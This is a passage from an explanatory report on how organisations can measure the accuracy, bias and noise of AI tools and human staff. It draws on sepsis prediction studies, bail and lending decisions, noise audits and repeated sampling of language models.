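Part of the gap came from different reference answers. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The Michigan team used clinical criteria. The original tool also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a prediction could be counted as correct when it only repeated the doctor's suspicion. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the original tool.

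Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. It did better than the original at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. These results supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, reasonably well. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

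Even so, one hospital could not have relied on another's results. The new version needed a cut-off score of 14 at one site and 37 at another to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At those cut-offs, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The test also left out some difficult cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A tool that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total, which is the figure a hospital would need to plan its staffing.

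Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each visit once, and 0.75 when they counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours. The first figure is the relevant one for a hospital that wants a daily list of patients to watch, and the second for a hospital that wants nurses to respond to each alert.

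### Outcomes, expert panels and calculated answers

The right answer to a case can come from what happened later, a panel of experts or a calculation. Later outcomes are usually the best source where they exist, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the decision. But an organisation needs many of them, and they can take years to arrive. An employer that wants to know which recruits stay for three years may have replaced the screening tool by the time it finds out.

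People also act on the tool's advice and so change the outcome. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the useful alert will then count as a false alarm. Acting on an alert can also make it more likely to count as correct. In the 2026 test, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert could prompt them to do. Sepsis that nobody treated was never counted. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched versions, which suggests that the switch did not distort the results much. But the old version had already been raising alerts, so the comparison cannot show how much alerts in general had affected the records.

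Many business decisions have no clear outcome, so an organisation has to ask experts what the right answer was. Experts are expensive, and they disagree. In one recent experiment, three readers graded knee X-rays on a five-grade scale, and their kappa was only 0.18. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Experts can settle on a single answer by discussing the case, but it may be the most senior person's answer. They should therefore write down their answers separately first, and the organisation should report how often those answers matched.

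For a few decisions, we can calculate the best option. Suppose a shop buys sandwiches for £4, sells them for £10 and throws away any left at the end of the day. Ordering one sandwich too few loses £6 of profit, and ordering one too many wastes £4. The best order covers demand on 6/(6+4), or 60%, of days. If demand is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, the shop should order 110. We can then measure how far a manager's order of 90 or a tool's order of 125 is from the best one, without waiting to see how many customers come in.

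The calculation depends on accurate figures for costs and demand. If a customer who finds the shelf empty also takes £5 of future business elsewhere, each missing sandwich costs £11 and the best order rises to about 123, which would make the tool's order nearly perfect. An organisation should check whether its conclusions still hold under reasonable changes to such assumptions. For decisions such as hiring or strategy, it will rarely be able to write a formula.

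### Reference answers that lean towards the tool

Reference answers can favour an AI tool if the tool learned from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with help from an AI tool and once without. The tool was designed to be right about 70% of the time. It had learned from a public collection of graded X-rays, and the 50 test images came from the same collection.

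The tool raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the collection's grades, a statistically significant gain. The researchers had a radiologist and two trainee radiologists regrade the images without seeing the original grades, the tool's output or the students' answers. This panel called 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

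Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 doubtful images. Seeing the tool's answer raised the students' agreement with the collection by 7.7 percentage points on those images, and by 2.5 points on the rest. On doubtful knees, the tool seems to have moved students towards the collection's way of grading, which was also the test's standard for a correct answer. When the researchers kept all 50 images and treated every doubtful knee as healthy, the benefit almost vanished. It was also not significant when they treated every doubtful knee as arthritic.

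This does not prove that the panel was right and the collection wrong. The panel's three readers had agreed so little with one another, and they graded more severely on average than the collection did. Baltay and colleagues also found no sign that the tool shared the collection's mistakes. On five images the panel found arthritis where the collection had recorded a healthy knee, and the tool had also indicated arthritis on three of them. The safer conclusion is that a tool's measured benefit can depend heavily on who supplies the answers, especially for borderline cases.

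Nobody had AI help with either set of grades. The danger is greater when experts see the tool's recommendation before writing the reference answer, because it can influence them. In the same experiment, the students changed 243 of their 2,550 answers after seeing the tool's.

Suppose a clerk and a tool each misjudge 10 of the same 100 claims, but never the same ones. Reviewers then set the reference answers while looking at the tool's output, and accept five of its ten mistakes. Those five now count as correct, so the tool appears to have made five errors. The clerk was right on all five but is marked wrong, so she appears to have made fifteen errors, three times as many as the tool, even though they are equally accurate.

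The same thing happens without a formal review if an organisation uses its past decisions as the right answers and staff made those decisions with the tool. The reviewers should therefore work without the tool's output, and should not be the people whose errors the organisation is counting. Letting them answer "unclear" also helps, as does reporting the results with and without the unclear cases.

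### Outcomes that nobody sees

The problem of selective labels is harder to solve, because careful reviewing is not enough. According to *The Selective Labels Problem*, it arises when people's earlier choices determine which outcomes we observe. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and its loan officers approve 700. The bank later runs a new tool on the same applications, and the tool would also have approved 700, but not quite the same ones.

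| Who approves | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and tool | 600 | 20 |
| Officers only | 100 | 15 |
| Tool only | 100 | unknown |
| Neither | 200 | unknown |

The officers approved 700 loans, of which 35 (5%) defaulted. The outcomes of these loans are known, so the tool can be tested on them, and the 600 that it approves have a default rate of 3.3%. This is the rate the bank would have if either the officers or the tool could refuse a loan. It cannot be used to judge how the tool would do alone, because the officers had already approved all 600 applicants.

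To find that out, the bank needs to know how many of the 100 applicants whom only the tool approves would have defaulted. If fewer than 15 would have, the tool's approvals lead to fewer defaults than the officers' approvals. The bank might look at borrowers with similar recorded facts and find that 8% of them defaulted. That would give the tool 28 defaults in total, fewer than the officers' total. However, the officers may have refused some of these applicants for reasons that aren't in the file, such as the news that an applicant's employer is about to close. If 25 of the 100 would have defaulted, the tool's total is 45, which is higher than the officers'.

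According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here even if the officers know nothing beyond the file. For example, if officers refuse everyone who has ever been bankrupt, the bank has no results from such borrowers to give more weight.

The bank can still check every refusal that the tool would add, though none of the added approvals, because it knows what happened to the 100 applicants whom only the officers approved. Of these, 15% defaulted. With the profits and losses in the earlier loan example, lending breaks even at a default rate of about 9%, so the tool would have been right to refuse these applicants as a group.

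A bank can find out whether applicants it normally refuses would repay by lending to a few of them, chosen at random. If 20% of them default and the average loss per loan is £1,200, 50 loans cost the bank £60,000. A large bank may think the information is worth that much, but a court could hardly release dangerous defendants at random to learn how they would behave.

### Lenient and strict judges

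An organisation with several decision-makers may already have some of the missing outcomes, because a lenient loan officer approves people whom a strict one would refuse. Suppose applications go to whichever officer is free, so that all officers see similar applicants. The lenient officer approves 80 in every 100 and the strict one approves 70. The bank knows which of the lenient officer's 80 borrowers defaulted. It can remove the ten that the tool rates riskiest, then compare defaults among the remaining 70 with defaults among the strict officer's 70.

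*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017 working paper; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2018) applied this method to bail. The data covered 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose pretrial release was decided by a judge. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on the released defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records, and tested it on about 111,000 cases not used in training.

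Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, and sorted them into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants. The second group jailed 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. When the algorithm selected the same number of extra people to jail from those the most lenient group had released, missed court dates fell by 20.1%. It could match the second group's 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 percentage points more.

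This comparison would make the algorithm look better than it is if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting risks that the records do not show, since the algorithm starts from the people they released. To check, the researchers trained a second model only on the lenient judges' releases and used it to predict how often people released by stricter judges would miss court. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions would have been too low, but they were about right.

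A tool that ranked every defendant would also release some whom the judges had jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 42% fewer people without more missed dates. They then tried the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. About 58% of the reduction in missed dates and 44% of the reduction in jailing remained. The leniency comparison is still the firmer evidence because it uses only observed outcomes.

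Judges may have been pursuing aims that the comparison leaves out. A judge who releases a defendant likely to miss court may be keeping a place in jail for someone violent, or trying not to jail even more Black and Hispanic defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias, and they tested for it where they had data. Ranking defendants by the risk of missing court also reduced rearrests by 11.1%, and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The algorithm kept almost all of its advantage when it was prevented from jailing more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had.

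That is a good answer for crime and race, but the data contained nothing about defendants' jobs or families, which a judge might care about for their own sake. Here Kleinberg and colleagues relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which half of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on predicted risk. Those judges' decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already achieving their aims would have ignored the guidelines. This evidence is weaker, since a judge may follow official guidelines simply because departures are harder to defend.

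The researchers chose bail partly because the law gives it a narrow purpose. They say it would be foolish to draw the same conclusions about sentencing, which also serves aims such as deterrence and retribution. By the same reasoning, this kind of comparison is more useful to a company for deciding which invoices to query than for deciding whom to promote. The researchers also calculated the gains as if judges always followed the algorithm. Only an experiment that gave the tool to some judges at random could show what they would do with it.

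Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate the average risk among White and Black defendants in New York. They attributed about two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the release decisions rather than to differences in risk.

To use this method, an organisation needs many cases, decision-makers who differ in leniency, and close to random assignment of cases. It can check the assignment by comparing the recorded facts of the cases each person receives. The method cannot help with a kind of applicant that every officer refuses, because there are no lenient decisions to learn from. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating consistent expert decisions as correct in such cases. That may be reasonable when training a tool, but a comparison of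 errors that did this would miss every mistake the experts share. The bank would do better to report a best and a worst case for those applicants.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a tool gets 20 of 200 cases wrong, an error rate of 10%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 200), or about 4 percentage points, so the tool's true error rate could plausibly be from 6% to 14%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and reducing it to one point would require about 3,500 cases.

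The difference between two error rates is harder to measure than either rate alone. If staff get 10% of one set of 200 cases wrong and the tool gets 8% of another 200 wrong, the difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. Giving both the same 200 cases helps, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. Suppose a clerk makes 20 errors and the tool makes 16, and 12 of these are on the same cases. The margin shrinks to 3.4 points, which is still larger than the difference itself. Only 12 cases separate the two, with the clerk wrong on eight and the tool wrong on four. A fair coin tossed 12 times would split at least that unevenly 39% of the time. If the same pattern continued, the organisation would need about 570 cases before the difference exceeded its margin.

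Asking more people to judge the same cases does not make up for having few cases. The students in Baltay and colleagues' experiment gave 2,550 answers with the tool's help, but these covered only 50 knees, and another 50 might have produced a different result.

A test needs enough rare cases, however many cases it has in total. A tool that catches all 50 frauds in a test could still miss up to about 6% of frauds in general. The panel judged only six of the 50 knees clearly healthy, and the tool was right about all six. A tool that wrongly found arthritis in a third of healthy knees would still have about a 9% chance of getting all six right.

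## Measuring bias and noise in people's judgments

Once an organisation has test cases and reference answers, it can measure the errors of its own staff. A tool that gets 10% of claims wrong would reduce errors in one office and increase them in another, so its results mean little without this baseline. The baseline should also show where the errors come from. An insurer should talk to a claims handler who is too harsh, but change its guidelines if the whole team is.

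### How bias and noise add up

Suppose three claims handlers each set reserves for the same three claims. A reserve is the money an insurer puts aside to pay a claim. The table gives their errors in thousands of dollars. A minus sign means the handler put aside too little.

| Handler | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −4 | −3 | −2 | −3 |
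| C | −1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

To summarise errors like these, statisticians usually square each one and take the average, which gives the mean squared error. Squaring stops overestimates from cancelling underestimates, and it gives large errors extra weight. The nine squares add up to 39, so the mean squared error is 39/9, or 4.33. Its square root is about 2.1, so the handlers are typically wrong by about $2,100.

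A simple formula splits this total into two parts:

Mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average of the nine errors. It is −1, which means reserves are $1,000 too low on average, and its square is 1.00. The remaining 3.33 is noise, the handlers' disagreement about the same claims.

Most of the noise is level noise, which comes from differences in overall severity. The handlers' averages are +1, −3 and −1, so they differ from the team's average by 2, −2 and 0. The average squared difference is 8/3, or 2.67.

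The rest is pattern noise, which comes from differences in how each handler reacts to particular claims. Handler A is $1,000 too high on average, but she is $2,000 too high on claim 1 and exactly right on claim 2. In thousands of dollars, her three errors differ from her own average by 1, −1 and 0. The differences are −1, 0 and 1 for Handler B, and 0, 1 and −1 for Handler C. The average of the squares of these nine differences is 6/9, or 0.67. Apart from rounding, the three parts add up to the total: 1.00 + 2.67 + 0.67 ≈ 4.33.

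The split shows how much each remedy could achieve. If every handler added $1,000 to every reserve, the mean squared error would fall from 4.33 to 3.33. If they instead agreed on a common level of severity without changing the team's average, the error would fall to 1.67. The insurer could also have all three handlers assess every claim and use the average. In this example, that would remove all the noise and leave each reserve $1,000 too low, but it would take three times as much staff time.

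The table cannot tell us whether Handler A always reserves too much for claims like claim 1, or was just in a gloomy mood that morning. Variation within one judge from one time to the next is occasion noise, and measuring it requires repeat judgments. With those, the noise splits into three parts:

Noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The last part, occasion noise, is half the average squared difference between people's first and second answers to the same cases. The average is halved because both answers contain occasion noise. If the handlers' answers changed by $1,000 each time, occasion noise would be 0.5, with the differences measured in thousands of dollars. The handlers must not recognise the claims the second time, so the insurer should wait some weeks between the two rounds and change the names and other details that don't affect the answer.

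Occasion noise can be large. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists assessed the severity of biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### When mistakes cancel out

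In the example, the handlers' average error was the same on every claim. Usually, a team's average error is larger on some cases than on others. The formula then has to use the average of the squared case-level biases instead of the square of the overall bias.

In the first section's table of insurance payouts, Tools A and B both had a mean squared error of 16,000. All of Tool A's error was case-level bias, and all of Tool B's was noise. The clerk's mean squared error was 18,000, of which 12,000 was case-level bias and 6,000 was noise.

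An insurer that calculated only overall bias and noise would therefore find nothing wrong with Tool A, even though the tool gets two in five claims wrong. A human team that always overpays on burst pipes and always underpays on stolen bicycles may likewise look unbiased and consistent.

### Running a noise audit

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers, because two different reserves for the same claim cannot both be right. Kahneman and his co-authors call this measurement a noise audit. They ran audits at two unnamed financial firms, with about 70 professionals at one and 50 at the other, roughly as follows:

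1. Managers of the team write several realistic case files that cover the problems the team usually meets. They also say how far apart they expect their staff's answers to be.
2. Everyone on the team gets the same files and works on them alone. At the two firms, staff spent about half a day on two to four cases, and everyone did so on the same day so that nobody could leak the cases.
3. Each person puts a dollar figure on each case, as in ordinary work. The firms did not tell staff that the exercise was about consistency, since that might have led them to compare notes.
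4. For each case, the researchers take every possible pair of people and divide the difference between their figures by the average of the two. The mean across all pairs is the noise index for that case.

Suppose the right reserve for claim 1 in the example was $20,000, and the handlers reserved $22,000, $16,000 and $19,000. The three pairs of reserves differ by 32%, 15% and 17% of each pair's average, so the noise index, which is the mean of these percentages, is about 21%. An auditor could calculate this index without knowing the right reserve.

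Executives at the two firms had expected differences of 5% to 10%. The average index was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other, and it was at least 34% in every case. Experience did not seem to help, as the average index among people with at least five years in the job was 46% at the first firm and 62% at the second. If the answers to a case follow a bell curve, an index of 48% means their standard deviation, which is the noise in the formula, is about 43% of the average answer.

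Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later reported similar results in a book also called *Noise* (2021). According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the three asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected among experts' judgments, and the median answer was 10%. Two of the three ran an audit at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies, and 43% between claims adjusters assessing identical claims.

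The book also describes a study in which 208 judges independently recommended punishments for 16 fictional cases. They were unanimous in recommending prison in only three. In one case, the average recommended term was 1.1 years, but one judge recommended 15 years.

These numbers show that executives can be badly wrong about their own staff, but another organisation should not assume that its noise is also around 50%. The numbers come from firms that the researchers had worked with, and each audit at the two financial firms used only a handful of cases. A written exercise also differs from real work in ways that could have raised or lowered the noise.

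Some organisations can measure level noise from their ordinary records. If cases are assigned to staff at random, large differences between their average decisions come from the staff rather than the cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite studies of asylum and immigration courts that found extreme differences between judges despite random assignment. Organisations cannot measure pattern noise from ordinary records, because each case normally goes to only one person.

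Differences in severity are not always errors. A strict judge may believe that releasing a dangerous defendant is much worse than jailing a harmless one, and a lenient judge may disagree. Society may want to allow that disagreement. A company that has written down its objective has less reason to allow differences in severity, because at most one level of severity can serve that objective best.

### Mistakes that people repeat

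An organisation can remove almost all the noise in people's judgments by averaging enough of their answers. But people also make mistakes that recur on the same kinds of case, and averaging does not remove the ones the whole team makes. A noise audit misses these shared mistakes because it measures how much people disagree.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looked for prediction mistakes in the New York bail decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues had studied. The test allows for judges who know something the records leave out, or who are unusually reluctant to jail people.

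Suppose a judge jails everyone whose risk of missing court is above some limit and releases everyone else. If she judges risk accurately, no group she releases should miss court more often than any group she jails would have, because the average risk is below her limit in every released group and above it in every jailed group. This holds even if we don't know her limit or what she learned in the courtroom. If 40% of the people she released from the riskiest tenth of defendants missed court, and at most 25% of those she jailed from the safest tenth would have, she could have met her own standards better by jailing some of the first group and releasing some of the second.

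Like Kleinberg and colleagues, Rambachan relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and used the most lenient judges' cases to work out the highest plausible rate at which jailed defendants would have missed court dates if released. Rambachan sorted defendants into ten risk levels with a model trained on people whom other judges had released.

The 2022 version of Rambachan's paper tested the 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. The test allowed each judge's limit to vary with the defendant's race and age. Twelve of the 25 (48%) failed. Correcting for the failures expected by chance in so many tests reduced the figure to 20%. The corrected figure was 32% when the limits could vary with race and the seriousness of the charge, instead of race and age. The published version also concludes that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes. The true share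 could be higher, because a judge who passes the test may still make mistakes that it cannot detect.

The judges who failed acted as if the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they were. Each of them made their worst mistake on defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. An organisation that knew this could tell in advance which of these judges' decisions to check.

The result depends on what judges are allowed to care about. A judge who jails people with long records because she thinks they deserve it could fail the test without misjudging anybody's risk. Also, of the groups Rambachan checked, only young Black defendants had cases whose assignment did not look random, and three-quarters of the worst mistakes concerned Black defendants when the limits varied with race and age. The departures from randomness were small, though, and a different way of estimating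 the jailed defendants' behaviour gave similar results.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found predictable mistakes in doctors' decisions about whom to test for a heart attack. They trained an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk and looked for cases where the doctor's decision differed from the one the estimate suggested. They then used those patients' later health to check whether the doctor's decision had been a mistake or the better choice.

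Doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and gained nothing from the test. They also failed to test some patients who were predictably at high risk and later became seriously ill or died. Doctors who fear lawsuits, or whose hospitals earn money from tests, might order too many, but neither motive explains why they would fail to test the patients most likely to need it. Misjudged risk explains both errors, so a hospital that simply told its doctors to order fewer tests could leave even more high-risk patients untested.

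People may repeat mistakes partly because they look at only a few of the facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which British magistrates decided on bail in invented cases. A rule with just two factors best described how 75.5% of them decided, although judges generally say they weigh many more. Someone who always ignores the same relevant fact will keep getting the same kinds of cases wrong. People also err in a consistent direction on tasks where the best answer can be calculated, such as ordering stock.

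### Why simple rules do so well

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. The experts and the formulas used the same information to predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole, and the experts were never more accurate than the formulas.

The best-known summary of this research, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In one count of its 136 studies, the formula did better in 63, the experts in 8, and the two performed about equally in 65. In other analyses, the formula was substantially better in as few as 33% of the studies.

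The formula therefore ties with the expert about as often as it wins. Kahneman and colleagues argue that ties should count as wins for the formula because it costs less. That is reasonable for an organisation with a limited budget, but a formula and an expert with equal accuracy may still make errors on different cases.

Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even a crude formula, without the best possible weights, can predict better than experts. A lender with no records of past defaults could choose six to eight facts that clearly bear on repayment, such as an applicant's assets and debts. It would put them on a common scale, then add the favourable ones and subtract the unfavourable ones, giving each the same weight. Kahneman and colleagues call this a reasoned rule, and report that in many settings it is about as accurate as a formula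 fitted to outcomes. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, so they lose some of their advantage on new cases.

A formula that imitates a person's judgments can do better than the person. Lewis Goldberg showed this in 1970 with clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from personality tests. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's diagnoses, without using information about which diagnoses were correct, and the formulas were generally somewhat more accurate than the psychologists. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues more recently found that a model trained to predict bail judges' decisions did better than the judges.

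A formula that learns only from an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because it leaves out her noise, even though it learns her prejudices. Suppose a loan officer estimates applicants' chances of default, and her mean squared error is 25. Mistakes that she repeats account for 9 of this, and changes in her opinion of the same file account for the other 16. A formula that copies her usual reasoning removes the error from her changes of opinion, so its mean squared error is 9.

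The formula also leaves out anything the officer knew that was not in the file. If this omission adds 5 to the formula's error, the total is 14, which is still much lower than hers. If it adds 20, the total is 29 and the bank should keep the officer.

An organisation that tests an AI tool should also test a simple rule on the same cases, such as one that gives equal weight to six facts about each case. If the tool does better than staff but no better than the rule, its advantage probably comes from consistency alone, which a spreadsheet could provide for much less money.

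### What experts know that a rule does not

Defenders of expert judgment reply that experts have more information than the formula. Meehl accepted that this could matter. He gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week, so a formula assigns a high probability to his going tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg can make a better prediction.

Grove and colleagues' results give this reply some support, because in the eight studies where experts did better, they had more data than the formula. But extra information often made experts' predictions worse. The formulas' advantage was larger in studies where the experts had interviewed the person, which suggests that people find it hard to tell information that should change a prediction, such as a broken leg, from information that shouldn't, such as a firm handshake. The managers who overruled the hiring test in Hoffman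 and colleagues' study may have made the same mistake.

Some people use extra information well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues of 62 bail judges, a minority of whom did better than an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not seen, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless. Adding these facts to a model improved its predictions of the more successful judges' decisions, so those judges were probably using them. The more successful judges were less likely to release defendants who faced aggravating circumstances or charges of violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. The sample was small, but the results suggest that judges differ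 in which extra facts they use.

Not every formula in use predicts better than people. Another study in the same review compared judges deciding alone with the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a points-based score that American courts use. The recommendations would have produced more errors than the judges did, particularly more false alarms about reoffending.

Rambachan's results suggest that an organisation can give some decisions to an algorithm and leave the rest to its experts. For the judges who failed the test, Rambachan calculated what would happen if an algorithm decided only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants. Depending on how much weight society gives to unnecessary jailing, the outcome ranged from no worse than the judges' decisions to about 20% better, even on pessimistic assumptions about the jailed defendants. When the algorithm made every decision,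 the outcome could be up to 25% worse. The judges may have known something useful about the medium-risk defendants, or their aims may have been close enough to society's that replacing them gained little.

An organisation can look for this kind of knowledge in its own staff. A bank, for example, could have loan officers write down, before each decision, whether they disagree with a simple rule's prediction and what they know that the rule leaves out. After enough loans have run their course, the bank can compare the officers' predictions with the rule's in the cases where they disagreed. For this to work, the bank must also have lent to some of the applicants whom the officers wanted to refuse. A noise audit will not reveal such knowledge, because everybody in the audit sees only the file.

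## Measuring bias and noise in an AI tool's recommendations

An organisation can test a tool's consistency more thoroughly than an employee's, because most tools keep no memory of earlier cases. Such a tool can assess the same claim fifty times in an afternoon without any answer influencing the next.

### Running the same case many times

In repeated sampling, researchers run a model several times on the same case. Suppose the right reserve for a claim is $20,000, and a language model proposes $21,000, $23,000, $21,000, $22,000 and $23,000 on five runs. The average is $22,000, so the model's case-level bias is +$2,000. With errors measured in thousands of dollars, the squared errors average 4.8. Of this, 4 is the squared bias and 0.8 is occasion noise, the variation from one run to the next. If the insurer used the average of four runs instead of a single answer, the noise would fall to 0.2,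 but the squared bias would stay at 4.

A fixed scoring formula has no occasion noise, so it gives the same score each time it is run on the same data. Scores for the same case can still vary if people enter the data differently. If one clerk records "water damage" and another records "burst pipe" for the same claim, the formula may give two different scores. An organisation auditing a formula should therefore have several people enter the same case from the original documents.

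With a language model, each run should be a new conversation with the documents and instructions that staff would use. The results also depend on the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word and that developers can often adjust. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so its answers hardly vary. This makes the tool look more reliable in an audit, but if the most likely answer to a claim is wrong, the model will give that answer nearly every time.

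Rare mistakes take many runs to find. A wrong answer that a model gives in one run out of 20, on average, has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs and about a 5% chance of not appearing in 60. Even so, an insurer that has 2,000 runs to use will usually learn more from running 200 claims ten times each than from running ten claims 200 times each.

Written advice is harder to compare than dollar figures, because two answers can recommend the same thing in different words. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) therefore ran each of 175 questions 20 times and had another language model sort the answers into groups. Two answers belonged in different groups only if nobody could sincerely hold both. They tested the sorting model on 87 sets of artificial answers whose correct grouping they knew, and it sorted every set correctly. An organisation that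 copies this method should still check some groups by hand, since a faulty classifier nearly ruined one of the tests of sponsored flights.

### Changing the wording but not the facts

Two managers rarely describe the same problem in the same words, so an audit that repeats one prompt can miss a large source of variation. The auditor should write several versions of each case that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and run each version several times. If the average answers to two versions differ by more than the variation between reruns of one version would explain, the wording is affecting the recommendation.

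Graham and colleagues tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 factual questions, such as whether goldfish have three-second memories. They asked each question neutrally and with two irrelevant additions, for example an offer of a tip and a threat. Each model answered every question 60 times, and took the same position every time on at least 17 of the 20. When a model's answers to a question varied much, most of the variation was between answers to the same version, so the additions made little difference.

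These questions have well-known answers, so the result may not apply to recommendations about suppliers or staff. For instance, Betley and colleagues found that changing an AI company's name could shift a model's forecast.

An organisation can choose whether the wording of prompts adds noise or bias to an AI tool's recommendations. If managers write their own prompts, differences in wording add noise, much as differences between managers do. A shared template removes that noise, but any effect its wording has will bias every answer.

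### One tool in place of many people

Suppose the insurer in the previous section replaces its three claims handlers with software that copies one of them exactly. Level noise and pattern noise disappear because they come from differences between handlers. Occasion noise also disappears because the software always gives the same answer to the same claim.

But the errors may be as large as before. On the three claims in that example, a copy of Handler A would have a mean squared error of 1.67, a copy of Handler B 9.67 and a copy of Handler C 1.67. These average 4.33, the same as the team's mean squared error before the change. An insurer that picked a handler to copy at random would turn all its noise into bias and, on average, have the same mean squared error.

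This affects particular customers differently. Handler A reserves $2,000 too much for claims like claim 1. When she was one of three handlers, this happened to about a third of those claims, but a copy of her handling every claim would do it to all of them. A tool's own oddities also recur across similar claims. For example, a language model that misreads a common clause in an insurance policy may do so on every claim under that policy.

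To reduce the overall error, a tool has to be more accurate than a typical member of staff, not just more consistent. Consistency still has an important advantage, because the organisation can find a repeated error and correct it.

### Correcting a known bias

Suppose an insurer compares past reserves with what the claims eventually cost. Its staff's errors average −$200, with a standard deviation of $900. The tool's errors average +$700, with a standard deviation of $300.

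| | Staff | Tool | Tool, minus $700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | −$200 | +$700 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | $900 | $300 | $300 |
| Mean squared error | 850,000 | 580,000 | 90,000 |
| Expected total error, 10,000 claims | −$2 million | +$7 million | 0 |

The staff's mean squared error is 200² + 900², or 850,000, and the tool's is 700² + 300², or 580,000. The tool is therefore better on a typical claim. But over 10,000 claims, the insurer should expect its staff to put aside $2 million too little in total and the tool to put aside $7 million too much.

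This happens because independent errors largely cancel out in a total, while a bias adds up with every claim. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of claims. For the tool it is $300 × 100, or $30,000, far less than $7 million. An insurer that cares about the accuracy of each reserve could therefore rank the staff and the tool differently from one that cares about the accuracy of the total.

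The insurer can avoid this choice by subtracting $700 from every reserve the tool proposes. This removes the expected surplus and reduces the mean squared error to 90,000. The insurer could also add $200 to every reserve its staff propose, but their mean squared error would fall only to 810,000, because most of their error is variation.

However, the insurer only knows the bias from a sample. If it measured the $700 bias on 200 claims, the margin of error is about $42 per claim, or about $420,000 over 10,000 claims.

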